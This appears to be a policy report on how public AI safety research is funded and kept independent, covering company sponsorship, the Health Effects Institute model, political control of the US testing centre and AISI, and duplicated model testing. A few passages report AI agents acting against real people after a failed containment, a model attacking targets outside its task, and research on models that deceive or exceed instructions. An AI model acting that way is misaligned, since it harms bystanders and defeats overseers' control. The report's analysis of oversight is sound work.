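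These percentages come from a scenario built on risk judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not forecasts. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of computing power improves safety. Gan also models one company at a time and represents its rivals as a deadline. The more reliable lesson is that the best source of computing power depends on how the company uses the rest of it, so a regulator would need to see figures on that use before setting a rule.

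The model is of little use for estimating what a public laboratory could achieve, because in it safety knowledge depends on the share of a company's computing power that goes to safety, not on the amount. It therefore cannot represent a separate institute with a fixed number of chips. A company that gave safety 5 per cent of a 200,000-chip computer would be using 10,000 chips, about 20 times as many as in the largest cluster of the Federation of American Scientists' proposal.

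### What $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion could buy

The budgets below are estimates, not published plans. They are based on assumed costs of $350,000 a year per employee and $3 an hour per chip.

| Yearly budget | Staff | Computing power | Left for contracts, facilities and grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 22 people, $7.7m | 50 chips, $1.3m | $1m |
| $100m | 170 people, $59.5m | 512 chips, $13.5m | $27m |
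| $1bn | 800 people, $280m | 16,000 chips, $420m | $300m |

A $10 million programme can do one or two things well, such as testing models for cyber risks, comparing open models from different countries, or supporting a small group of theorists. The American centre's reports on DeepSeek and Kimi K3 show that roughly this much money is enough to produce useful tests. A programme of this size could not cover every serious risk, replace its tests as models solve them, and also run a large grant programme. A government with this budget should probably use software that others have released, such as AISI's Inspect, and choose a subject that larger institutes neglect.

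About $100 million a year would pay for a broad testing institute, with teams for biology, cyberattacks, safeguards and loss of control. That budget could also include $15 million for about 25 grants of the average size in AISI's £27 million Alignment Project. The same $100 million could instead support an alignment laboratory at least as large as Resolution seems likely to be. A government that also wanted a highly secure facility would need about $150 million to $300 million more to build it.

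With $1 billion a year, a public laboratory could train fairly large models of its own, changing one part of the training at a time to study when a model starts to deceive people or exceed its instructions. Outsiders can rarely do this with a company's model. Its 16,000 chips would match the number Meta used for Llama 3.1, so its models would still be well behind the frontier. It would also have trouble spending the money well. A staff of 800 is several times the size of AISI's technical team, and hiring that many specialists quickly would probably push up pay and draw people away from other safety work. Even $200 million in grants would cover about 330 projects, more than three times the number of very promising proposals Irving counted in the Alignment Project's first round. A government would do better to build up to this budget over several years.

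## Company money and the independence of research

A public programme can do more with its budget if it accepts money, computing power or model credits from AI companies. But its research may show that those companies' models are dangerous, or support rules that would cost them money. A company can influence such research even if nobody falsifies a result.

Company money has long been a problem for the independence of medical research. According to Medical Xpress (2017), a drug company that pays for a trial can affect which question the researchers ask, how they design and run the study, how they analyse the data, which results they report and how favourably they describe them.

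### Five ways to influence research

**Choice of question.** A funder can change what a field studies just by choosing which questions to pay for. *Corporate Influence as the Modern ‘Thought Police’ of AI Research* (Varma, 2026), an essay by a writer who works with the anti-corruption group Transparency International, argues that company money draws AI researchers towards drug discovery and away from equally important work, such as how proteins behave in natural environments. The essay does not measure this effect. In AI safety, it is documented that companies backing the Alignment Project could score applications by their own criteria. A company may have used this power to avoid an awkward question, but that is not documented.

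A company can decide which outsiders study its unreleased models. According to The Star, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. This access gave AISI influence, but AISI could also lose it. Anthropic later left AISI out of the testing of Mythos 5.1, though there is no evidence that it was punishing AISI for its findings. A tester might also soften a report to protect its access, which would be hard to detect.

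Varma writes that companies sometimes make university researchers sign non-disclosure agreements before working with them. A documented example in AI safety is METR's arrangement with Anthropic to publish METR's risk assessments but leave out the company's secrets. There are good reasons to keep some details private, such as how to get round a safeguard. A company might also call an embarrassing result a secret, but this is only a possibility.

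Researchers who need another grant have a reason not to annoy the people who award it. Redwood Research's income fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned 2026 newsletter article that cites the group's tax filing. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had $6.5 million in assets left, enough for about two more years at that rate. The filing gives no reason for the fall, and a large grant may simply have ended. The risk of such a fall might make researchers more cautious about what they publish.

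**Future jobs.** Researchers and officials may hope to work for a company they are studying or advising the government about. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang was at the data company Scale AI in February 2026, when he and his colleagues published a study of whether language models help novices with biology tasks that could be misused. He has worked at OpenAI since June, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, now leads international affairs at Anthropic (Reid 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected Zhang's study or Clifford's advice.

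### What medicine has measured

The best measurements of sponsors' influence come from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. For Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and four colleagues collected 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by makers of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. They expressed most of the differences as risk ratios:

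risk ratio = share of company-sponsored studies with an outcome / share of other studies with it

A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harm favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
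| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 per cent of independent studies of a product found that it worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 per cent of company-sponsored studies did. If 80 per cent of independent studies had conclusions that agreed with their results, about 66 per cent of company-sponsored studies would.

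Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products worked, low on overall conclusions and very low on harm. The confidence interval for harm is so wide that company-sponsored studies could be anywhere from a third less likely to almost three times as likely as other studies to report favourable results. Another 19 papers compared the size of the products' benefits, but their findings were mixed and they reported their data too differently to combine.

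Company-sponsored studies were no worse on most standard checks of method, such as how patients were assigned to treatments and followed up. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks could not explain the industry bias they found. A reviewer who looked only at a study's methods might therefore miss the sponsor's influence.

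The review can't show that company money caused all of the difference, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. Companies may pay for a trial when they have good reason to think a product works, while public funders test more doubtful ones. This selection would produce more favourable results without any bias, but it would not easily explain why the conclusions of company-sponsored studies agreed less well with their results, though only six papers measured this. The review also gives averages, which don't show whether a particular study is wrong.

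### How much of this applies to AI

The medical evidence is most relevant when an AI company pays someone to judge its own model, as Anthropic does with Accenture. An AI evaluator may have more freedom than a medical researcher, since the evaluator chooses the questions, the number of attempts and the computing power for each one. AISI found that more computing power made models look more capable, so an evaluator who stopped early could reach a reassuring answer without being dishonest.

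The direction of any bias is harder to predict in AI safety research than in medicine. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to work. An AI company may want a test to show that its model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, or that it hacks better than a rival's model and so is worth buying. Anthropic itself announced Mythos's hacking skills. Mathematical research on alignment may have no product for its results to favour, so company money is more likely to affect which questions researchers study than what they conclude.

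For these reasons, the figure of 1.27 should not be applied to AI, where nobody appears to have made a similar measurement. A study could compare how often companies, evaluators they pay and evaluators who take no company money judge the same models' safeguards adequate. It would need about 200 tests from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as 50 per cent versus 64 per cent. Even AISI has tested only a few dozen models, so this evidence could take years to collect.

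### Who pays for the AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab is a large example of mixed funding. On top of the government's £100 million, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' contribution is cash.

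At face value, the two companies are providing up to two-thirds of the total. The credits probably cost them less than face value to supply. If supplying each pound's worth cost 40p (an invented figure), the companies would be giving up £80 million and their share would be about 44 per cent.

The lab has some protection because the companies' support comes as credits, which can't pay salaries. Its scientists will presumably depend on public money for their pay and on the companies for their experiments. If OpenAI stopped its support, the lab would keep its staff but might have to rebuild tools designed around OpenAI's models. Having two rival suppliers makes this less serious. Google DeepMind may also offer access to its models, and Basecamp Research, a British company, will share its AI models for biology.

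The lab will first try to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. If it succeeds, the results will also be good publicity for the companies' models. Neither task involves measuring whether those models could help someone make a weapon, although the lab's wider remit includes risks that AI creates. The government may have left that testing to AISI, which already does similar work. There is no evidence that the companies chose the lab's first tasks.

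A conflict is more likely in the lab's work with Britain's medicines regulator. That work will include informing the rules for medicines designed by AI, and companies that supply models to drug developers have an interest in those rules. The lab could declare its company support whenever it gives advice, and ask scientists with no ties to the companies to check that advice.

The Cabinet Office describes the lab as an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. The announcement did not name the committee's members or explain who will decide what the lab publishes. These details matter for Britain's ambition, reported by Reid, to be an "honest broker" in monitoring AI. Other governments are less likely to accept Britain in that role if they think its institutions favour their corporate backers.

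### Evaluators who need access, and donors with ties

An evaluator can refuse company money and still depend on companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that METR spread its funding across several donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, to avoid relying on any one of them. METR still needs companies to share unreleased models, and has acknowledged that no law requires them to.

OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR less than three months after METR's embarrassing report on the Hugging Face attack. It is mildly reassuring that OpenAI evidently did not shut out this critic, but one case can't show how companies treat critics in general, or what other evaluators decide not to publish.

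Philanthropic money can also be connected to a developer. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, the main philanthropic funder of AI safety research. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, and joined the company's technical staff in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The newsletter found no evidence that his job had affected Coefficient Giving's grants. It quotes Karnofsky acknowledging that many employees have social ties to the AI safety community, and cites a post in which Coefficient Giving itself argues that the field needs more funders.

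Relying on a single large funder would be a concern even without this connection. The founder of Coordinal Research, a small AI safety organisation, wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He was not neutral, since Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million. Coefficient Giving's money also reaches public programmes, such as a $10.9 million AI safety programme that the US National Science Foundation ran in partnership with it.

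The newsletter also alleges that the main funder of SaferAI, a non-profit that scores companies' safety practices, is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and observes its board meetings. It claims that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its scoring method. Anthropic consistently comes first in SaferAI's ratings, but SaferAI has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, which is some evidence against simple favouritism.

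The newsletter includes no reply from SaferAI, Tallinn or Anthropic, so this remains an unconfirmed allegation. It also gives the same figure, $336 million, for Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and for its spending on all causes since 2011. Its estimate that the funder provides 30 to 40 per cent of all AI safety money therefore needs checking.

These ties could become more important. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which the newsletter estimates could come to $37.8 billion. They named no recipients. If 1 per cent went to AI safety research, that would be $378 million, more than twice Resolution's grant. Many researchers might then depend for funding on part-owners of a company whose models they study.

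### How the Health Effects Institute handles its sponsors

American carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about the health research behind vehicle emissions rules. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to produce research both sides could accept, according to its then president's testimony to Congress (Greenbaum, 2012, in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*).

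The EPA and the vehicle industry normally provide equal or nearly equal shares of the Health Effects Institute's core funding, according to the institute's *HEI Sponsors*. In 1986 the industry's half came from 24 vehicle and engine makers, according to *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. If they had paid equally, each would have provided about 2 per cent of the total, so the loss of any one company would have done little damage. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic are each providing up to a third of the AI Biosecurity Lab's support, measured at face value.

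The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has a board, a Research Committee and a separate Review Committee. The sponsors have to agree to the board's members, none of whom can work for a sponsor. The board appoints both committees without asking for the sponsors' approval, according to slides from HEI.

Every five years the Health Effects Institute (HEI) asks its sponsors, scientists and others what it should study. HEI's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) explains that sponsors can make suggestions, but the committees decide the priorities. The Research Committee invites applications, outside experts score them, and the committee recommends the best to the board. The committee then checks the researchers' progress. Independent auditors also examine studies that involve human subjects or are likely to affect regulation.

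When a study ends, the Review Committee evaluates it. Its members had no part in choosing or conducting the study, so they have no earlier decision to defend. At least two of each study's reviewers specialise in medical statistics, and HEI has a contractual right to the underlying data. The committee writes a commentary on the study's strengths and weaknesses, which HEI publishes with the full results, whether or not they suit the sponsors. HEI does not recommend policies.

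A major test of this system came when HEI reanalysed two American studies, Harvard Six Cities and the American Cancer Society study, which had linked fine-particle air pollution to earlier deaths and were central to decisions about air-quality rules. HEI's board appointed a panel of independent experts to oversee the work, and other experts reviewed it. The reanalysis, published in 2000, broadly confirmed the original findings, even though those findings supported stricter limits on pollution that the sponsors' vehicles helped to cause.

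The independent check did not end the dispute. Critics of the EPA's rules objected that the public still could not see the original data, which included confidential health information, and in 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for it. HEI promises openness, but it can't publish personal medical data. An independent team can check confidential data on the public's behalf, but that will not satisfy people who distrust the team.

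HEI has continued to publish findings that some of its sponsors may not like. One recent study found that national limits on exhaust emissions had probably reduced adverse birth outcomes, according to HEI's annual report, Health Effects Institute (2025). Another, from its energy programme, which the oil and gas industry helps to fund, found that oil and gas activity was the main source of air pollution around the study sites. These examples show that sponsors have not been able to stop every unwelcome result, but HEI chose them itself, so they don't prove that sponsors have never influenced its research.

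AI programmes can copy HEI's committees more easily than its access to evidence. HEI's researchers can measure the air beside a road without a carmaker's permission, while an AI researcher can't study an unreleased model unless the developer agrees. HEI's process is also too slow for tests that must finish before a model is released. It would work better for multi-year research, or for rechecking a disputed result that a government wants to base a rule on.

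### A checklist for joint programmes

The table adapts HEI's rules to a joint AI programme, adds terms on model access and jobs, and compares them with what the British government announced about the AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026.

| Subject | Terms to agree | What the government announced |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Companies provide no more than half of the support, counting credits at what they cost to supply | Companies provide up to two-thirds at face value |
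| Duration | Companies commit for several years and can't withdraw because of a result | No time period |
| Board | No member works for a sponsor | An independent non-profit, with no details of its board |
| Choice of projects | A committee that sponsors do not appoint makes the final choice | An advisory committee that includes industry experts; its powers are unclear |
| Review | People who did not choose or supervise a project judge its results | No details |
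| Publication | No sponsor can veto a result, and any delay has a fixed limit | No details |
| Model access | Researchers can test the sponsors' own models and publish comparisons | Access to the models, but no stated right to test or compare them |
| Jobs and other ties | Staff and advisers declare their ties and stay out of decisions that affect them | No details |

The lab may still adopt all of these terms, and its agreements with the companies may already include some of them. According to Stan, the government announced the lab without naming a director, a location or a start date. The terms will be easiest to settle before the lab starts work, because it will have less bargaining power once its tools rely on the companies' models.

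The rules on publication and model access are the most urgent. Without them, the lab could discover that a sponsor's model gives dangerous advice and be unable to tell anyone. But it can't copy the Health Effects Institute's rule and publish everything, since some biological findings could help people make weapons. A security reviewer with no ties to the companies should decide which details to remove. The lab could then at least publish that it did the study and describe in general terms what it found.

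Equal funding from government and industry is less urgent than keeping companies from vetoing publication. A company that provides a tenth of the funding but can veto publication has more control over the results than one that provides half and has no veto.

### What company support adds

A public body that refused all company support would lose a lot. At face value, the credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab are worth more than three times AISI's planned budget for 2026–27. The AI chipmaker Nvidia has pledged $250 million worth of computing power for AI safety research in Britain, according to Stan. Companies can also offer things that are hard to buy, such as early access to restricted models and help from the engineers who built them.

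If the lab refused this support, it would still depend on the companies' models and would have to buy credits with money that could otherwise pay scientists. Public research money is also scarcer than it used to be. Varma cites figures showing that US federal spending on research and development fell from 1.86 per cent of national income in 1964 to 0.63 per cent in 2022, while the private sector's share of the national total rose to over 70 per cent.

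The case for accepting company support is strongest when the company and the public want the same result and others can check it. A vaccine that doesn't work should fail in clinical trials, whichever company's model helped to design it. The case is weakest when researchers judge a sponsor's own model, because the company may prefer a particular answer and outsiders may be unable to repeat the test.

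The AI Biosecurity Lab could therefore use the companies' credits to work on vaccines and leave AISI to test whether their models help people make weapons. AISI would still need the companies to supply the models, but taxpayers would pay for the tests. If the government wanted companies to share that cost, it could ask all the large developers to pay into one fund and let an independent board choose the evaluators.

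## Political control of government programmes

Government funding frees AI safety research from company sponsors, but ministers can still influence it. They can choose who runs the programme, how much it can spend, what it studies and whether its findings are released outside government, so they seldom need to ask a scientist to change a result.

Control over appointments has an effect even when nobody loses a job, because a director whom the government can dismiss at any time has a reason to avoid displeasing ministers. Control over the budget is less precise, since a cut also hurts work that ministers like. A change to a body's mandate, the list of tasks it is supposed to do, can remove an awkward subject without removing any staff. If the government blocks publication, the research can continue and the government can still learn from it, but outside researchers can't check the results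 and voters may never hear of them.

### CAISSI from April to December 2026

The American testing centre, called CAISI until the autumn, lost its director in April. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The change of director is well established, but the reason for it is not. The article attributes it partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, without identifying who gave that explanation. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, first reported that Burns would leave the centre altogether, then corrected the story.

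Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation and named Arvind Raman, who heads the parent institute, NIST, as the centre's acting director, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. The centre still had no permanent leader in early November.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported on 5 May that the department had announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month the department removed the section of its website describing the agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. The agreements may well have stayed in force, since two unnamed people familiar with the centre's work said it was still testing frontier models.

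On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before other trusted partners receive it. The order also states that this system does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

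The order also creates a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills and assigns it to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the assessments. The testing centre's mandate, according to NIST, is to lead unclassified evaluations, so the order puts some of the most sensitive cyber testing under other agencies.

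A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. The Journal's headline linked the decision to growing national-security concerns. The report relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The administration does not appear to have published the instruction, so its exact terms are unclear.

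The pause was partial. On 17 July the centre released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (NIST, 2026), which judged the Chinese model to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber skills similar to those of an American model from February. The joint report with AISI on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, also came out in July. The centre has since issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing, according to NIST. But in late November the GLM-5.2 report was still the newest assessment on its web page.

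Both July reports covered models that anyone can download. This fits the security explanation, because criminals can test such models themselves and would learn little from a government report. But the government could also be publishing the faults of foreign products while withholding those of American ones. The evidence can't show which explanation is right, partly because the centre had already published assessments of Chinese models before the pause, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. Selective publication would give readers a distorted picture even if every number in the reports was right.

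The pause drew criticism from the president's own party. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Budd also supported the NSA's work on AI and accepted that some findings might have to stay secret. There is no evidence that his letter led to the July reports.

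On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A Reuters summary published by CNA attributed the plan to an unnamed White House official, who said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for it. An unnamed Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, the White House gained a direct role in running the centre at about the time Burns lost his job.

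In November two former officials said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two reports support each other, since a current White House official and former officials gave broadly similar accounts. But an informal arrangement may leave no document that an outsider could check.

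Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, but neither report gives an example of this. The case is good evidence of political control over the centre's leadership and fairly good evidence of control over its publications, but it is not evidence that anyone falsified a result.

In November the White House replaced Cairncross, one of the two bosses in the new reporting line, with Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. It is unclear whether CAISSI staff now report to her.

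On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim to hold the first meetings of their board committees by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) mentions no role for CAISSI. A month earlier Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights non-profit, had asked what government testing was for if companies were also hiring their own evaluators, and the December plan did not resolve that question.

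### Why a government might want this control

Some findings are dangerous to publish. If CAISSI found that a new model could break into software used by most hospitals, a full report would help attackers until the hospitals had fixed it.

This is a good reason to delay or remove details, but a weaker reason to stop reporting altogether. The centre could say immediately that a model had failed a test, and explain how it failed once the problem was fixed. AISI published the rate at which GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task, which warned people about the model without giving them a method of attack.

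Elected governments are also entitled to direct their agencies. Voters can remove a president but not a government scientist, so a research body that set its own budget and tasks would be accountable to nobody. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five priorities for the centre: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure use, and protecting American AI from adversaries. An administration can reasonably choose these priorities, but research on other subjects, such as how people might lose control of AI, then depends on staff fitting it in. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the focus on national security was overshadowing consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

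The democratic argument is much stronger for setting priorities than for hiding results, because voters need the results to judge the government. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. They voted five months after the reported order to pause the centre's reports.

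Closeness to the White House could also make CAISI more useful, because an official who works beside the decision-makers is more likely to be heard than one who sends them reports from another department. In June the centre appears to have tested an Anthropic model only days before American export controls forced the company to withdraw it, yet the test results seem to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

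Supporters of the move also hope it will bring more money, but the centre's budget was still about $10 million at the end of November. The arrangement may also depend too much on individuals, as Cairncross's departure shows. The government could have had the influence and still informed the public by giving advisers the full results and publishing a shorter version later.

### AISI under friendlier ministers

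British ministers can control AISI in all the same ways because it is a directorate. In February 2025, they renamed it and narrowed its mandate. Renaming the American centre four months later may have changed less in practice. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the centre's primary role "more or less the same".

In November 2026, Downing Street published a letter from AISI warning that AI could outrun human control. Andy Burnham announced new AI policies the same day, and the letter supported them. This shows that AISI can give the public bad news about AI when the prime minister wants people to hear it, but not what would happen if AISI had a finding he would rather keep quiet.

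AISI's account of its failed containment is better evidence of its freedom from political control, because a government gains little by admitting that its laboratory let AI agents act against real people. AISI also published its GPT-6 Astra results days after news broke that the White House wanted companies to withhold new models from British testers. A minister anxious about relations with Washington might have asked it to wait.

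AISI's close ties to the government have not stopped it from publishing. Its chief technology officer has also advised the prime minister, and its interim director from September 2025 was a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency, according to Transformer. The difference between AISI and CAISSI in 2026 therefore comes more from how their governments behaved than from their legal form. A future British minister could tell AISI to stop publishing without asking Parliament to change the law.

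### Legal protections

Governments can give up some of this control in advance. No single protection covers all four levers.

| Protection | What it limits | What it leaves to the government |
|---|---|---|
| A law that creates the body | Changes to its mandate | Appointments, yearly budgets and publication, unless the law also covers them |
| A fixed term for the director | Dismissals | Budget, mandate and publication |
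| A multi-year budget | Sudden cuts | Appointments, mandate and publication |
| A duty to publish | Suppression of results | Appointments, budget and mandate |
| A board at arm's length from ministers | Appointments and instructions about particular findings | Budget, and the mandate if ministers can rewrite it |

The United States came closest to the first of these with H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later. As of early August, the full House had not scheduled a vote, according to Modern Action, a website that helps people write to Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Its supporters would then have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control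 both chambers.

The bill would require the commerce secretary to maintain a testing centre and would list its duties, including assessing American and foreign models. The committee added the task of tracking AI systems that do AI research. Under the law, a secretary could no longer abolish the centre by announcement. But the law would expire after five years, and although it would authorise $20 million a year, Congress would still have to provide the money in its normal budget.

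The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would not have protected Burns from dismissal, because the secretary appoints the director, who has no fixed term and no protection from being fired. The bill says the director "may" publish evaluations but does not require it. This would give a director some legal support for refusing an order to stay silent, but a director who expected to be fired for refusing might not use it.

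The bill would also let companies block some publication, because the centre would need a company's consent to release information the company had provided. If courts decided that this rule covered the results of tests on an unreleased model, a company could suppress an embarrassing report. Lawmakers could prevent this by protecting companies' technical secrets but stating that the centre owns its findings.

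The bill may do most for CAISSI's influence by including its director in every White House process on AI policy and letting the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. That would ease the coordination problems that the White House official gave as the reason for moving staff, and the staff could stay in the Commerce Department.

A fixed term would make it harder to remove a director over an unwelcome report. A five-year term would also run past the next presidential election. But the law would have to say what counts as a good reason for dismissal, or the term would offer little protection. American courts might reject such a rule. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, although she ran a whole agency and CAISSI's director is a more junior official. A fixed term also doesn't help while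 the post is empty, but a law could set a deadline for filling it.

A multi-year budget would probably have changed little for CAISSI in 2026, since its regular funding stayed the same while its leaders changed. It would help more with hiring, because a researcher who gives up a company job wants to know the new post will last. Britain has planned AISI's funding several years ahead, but the plan is not law and a later government could change it.

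A duty to publish would address the June pause most directly, but the exception would be hard to write because an exemption for anything that concerns "national security" could cover almost every report on a model's hacking skills. A narrower rule might let the government withhold only details that would help someone carry out an attack, steal a model or cheat on a later test. The withholding could end after 90 days unless officials gave written reasons for extending it. The centre would still have to say publicly which model it had tested and broadly what it found, and a committee of lawmakers with security clearance could read the rest.

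Companies that supply models voluntarily might cooperate less if they knew bad results would become public. A government could also avoid the duty to publish by never ordering the test, so the law would need to name the dangers the centre must test for. Someone inside the centre also has to insist on publishing, so the duty is more valuable if the director has a fixed term.

An arm's-length body would limit political control further. Ministers would provide the money and Parliament or Congress would set the task, but a board would appoint the director and decide what to publish. The Health Effects Institute's board already protects its research committees from sponsors in this way. However, security agencies may share less with an outside body, and ministers may ignore it. Such a body would suit long-term research better than urgent tests that use state secrets.

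Most American proposals to move the centre would not create this distance. The draft Great American AI Act, from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would take the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. Some lawmakers have considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead, according to Transformer. Each has a secretary who answers to the president, so a move would change which politician controls the centre. A move may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as the Energy Department's supercomputers and national-security expertise.

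Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to let the NSA review powerful models before release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and a company would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model, according to MeriTalk. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. The NSA would have authority over companies that CAISSI lacks, but secrecy is normal at an intelligence agency, so the public would probably learn less and find it even harder to tell whether politics had affected a result.

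## Duplication and the division of work

A company with a powerful new model tests it in-house first. It may then share the model with hired auditors, an American agency, AISI and the European Commission, and they will look for many of the same dangers. Critics can fairly ask what each additional test adds.

Their best argument starts with the shortage of qualified people. If five governments each spent five months building a cyber range like AISI's Zero Energy, they would use 25 months of team time on tests that the newest models might already be able to solve. The same engineers could instead have studied a danger nobody was testing for.

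Repeated tests can also delay a release. If three governments each took 30 days and insisted on testing one after another, a company would wait 90 days to release its model, and hospitals would wait just as long for a model that might find flaws in their software. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models before AISI did, which created a small queue of this kind. And if a government pays for research that companies would have done anyway, the only effect is to save the companies money at taxpayers' expense.

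These costs are real, but how much they matter depends on what the repeated work finds and what it replaces.

### When a second test is worth paying for

Suppose a company's testers miss a certain serious flaw 30 per cent of the time, and a public team is exactly as good. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, both miss the flaw 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the second team catches nothing that the first one missed. In general,

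chance that both miss = 0.09 + 0.21r

Here *r* is the correlation between the teams' errors, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are identical.

| Correlation | Both teams miss the flaw | Extra flaws the second team catches, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 0 |

A second team is therefore most useful when its methods, data and incentives differ from the company's. It doesn't have to be as skilled. If it misses the flaw 40 per cent of the time, but for unrelated reasons, there is a 12 per cent chance that both teams miss it. That chance would be higher with a second team that was as skilled as the company's but whose misses had a correlation of 0.5 with the company's.

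Each additional team finds fewer new flaws. A third team with a 30 per cent miss rate and unrelated errors would catch about six more flaws in every 100, compared with 21 for the second. The critics' objection is therefore much stronger against a fifth tester than against a second.

Nobody appears to have measured this correlation for AI testers, but a small experiment shows how it can matter. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on the same school maths problems. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Singapore's team first got a score of 89.9 per cent, while the other two got about 95 and 96 per cent. The teams compared their code and records and traced the gap to limits on the length of the model's answers and to how their software picked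 out the final answer. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2 per cent.

Singapore might have understated the model's maths ability if it had worked alone. If all three teams had copied Singapore's settings, they would probably have got the same wrong result.

The teams also got different scores on a reading test (73.3, 77.5 and 82.7), although none of them had made an obvious mistake. The Americans scored highest after spending more time on their instructions and asking the model to reason step by step. A reader would have to compare the results to see how much the score depends on the tester.

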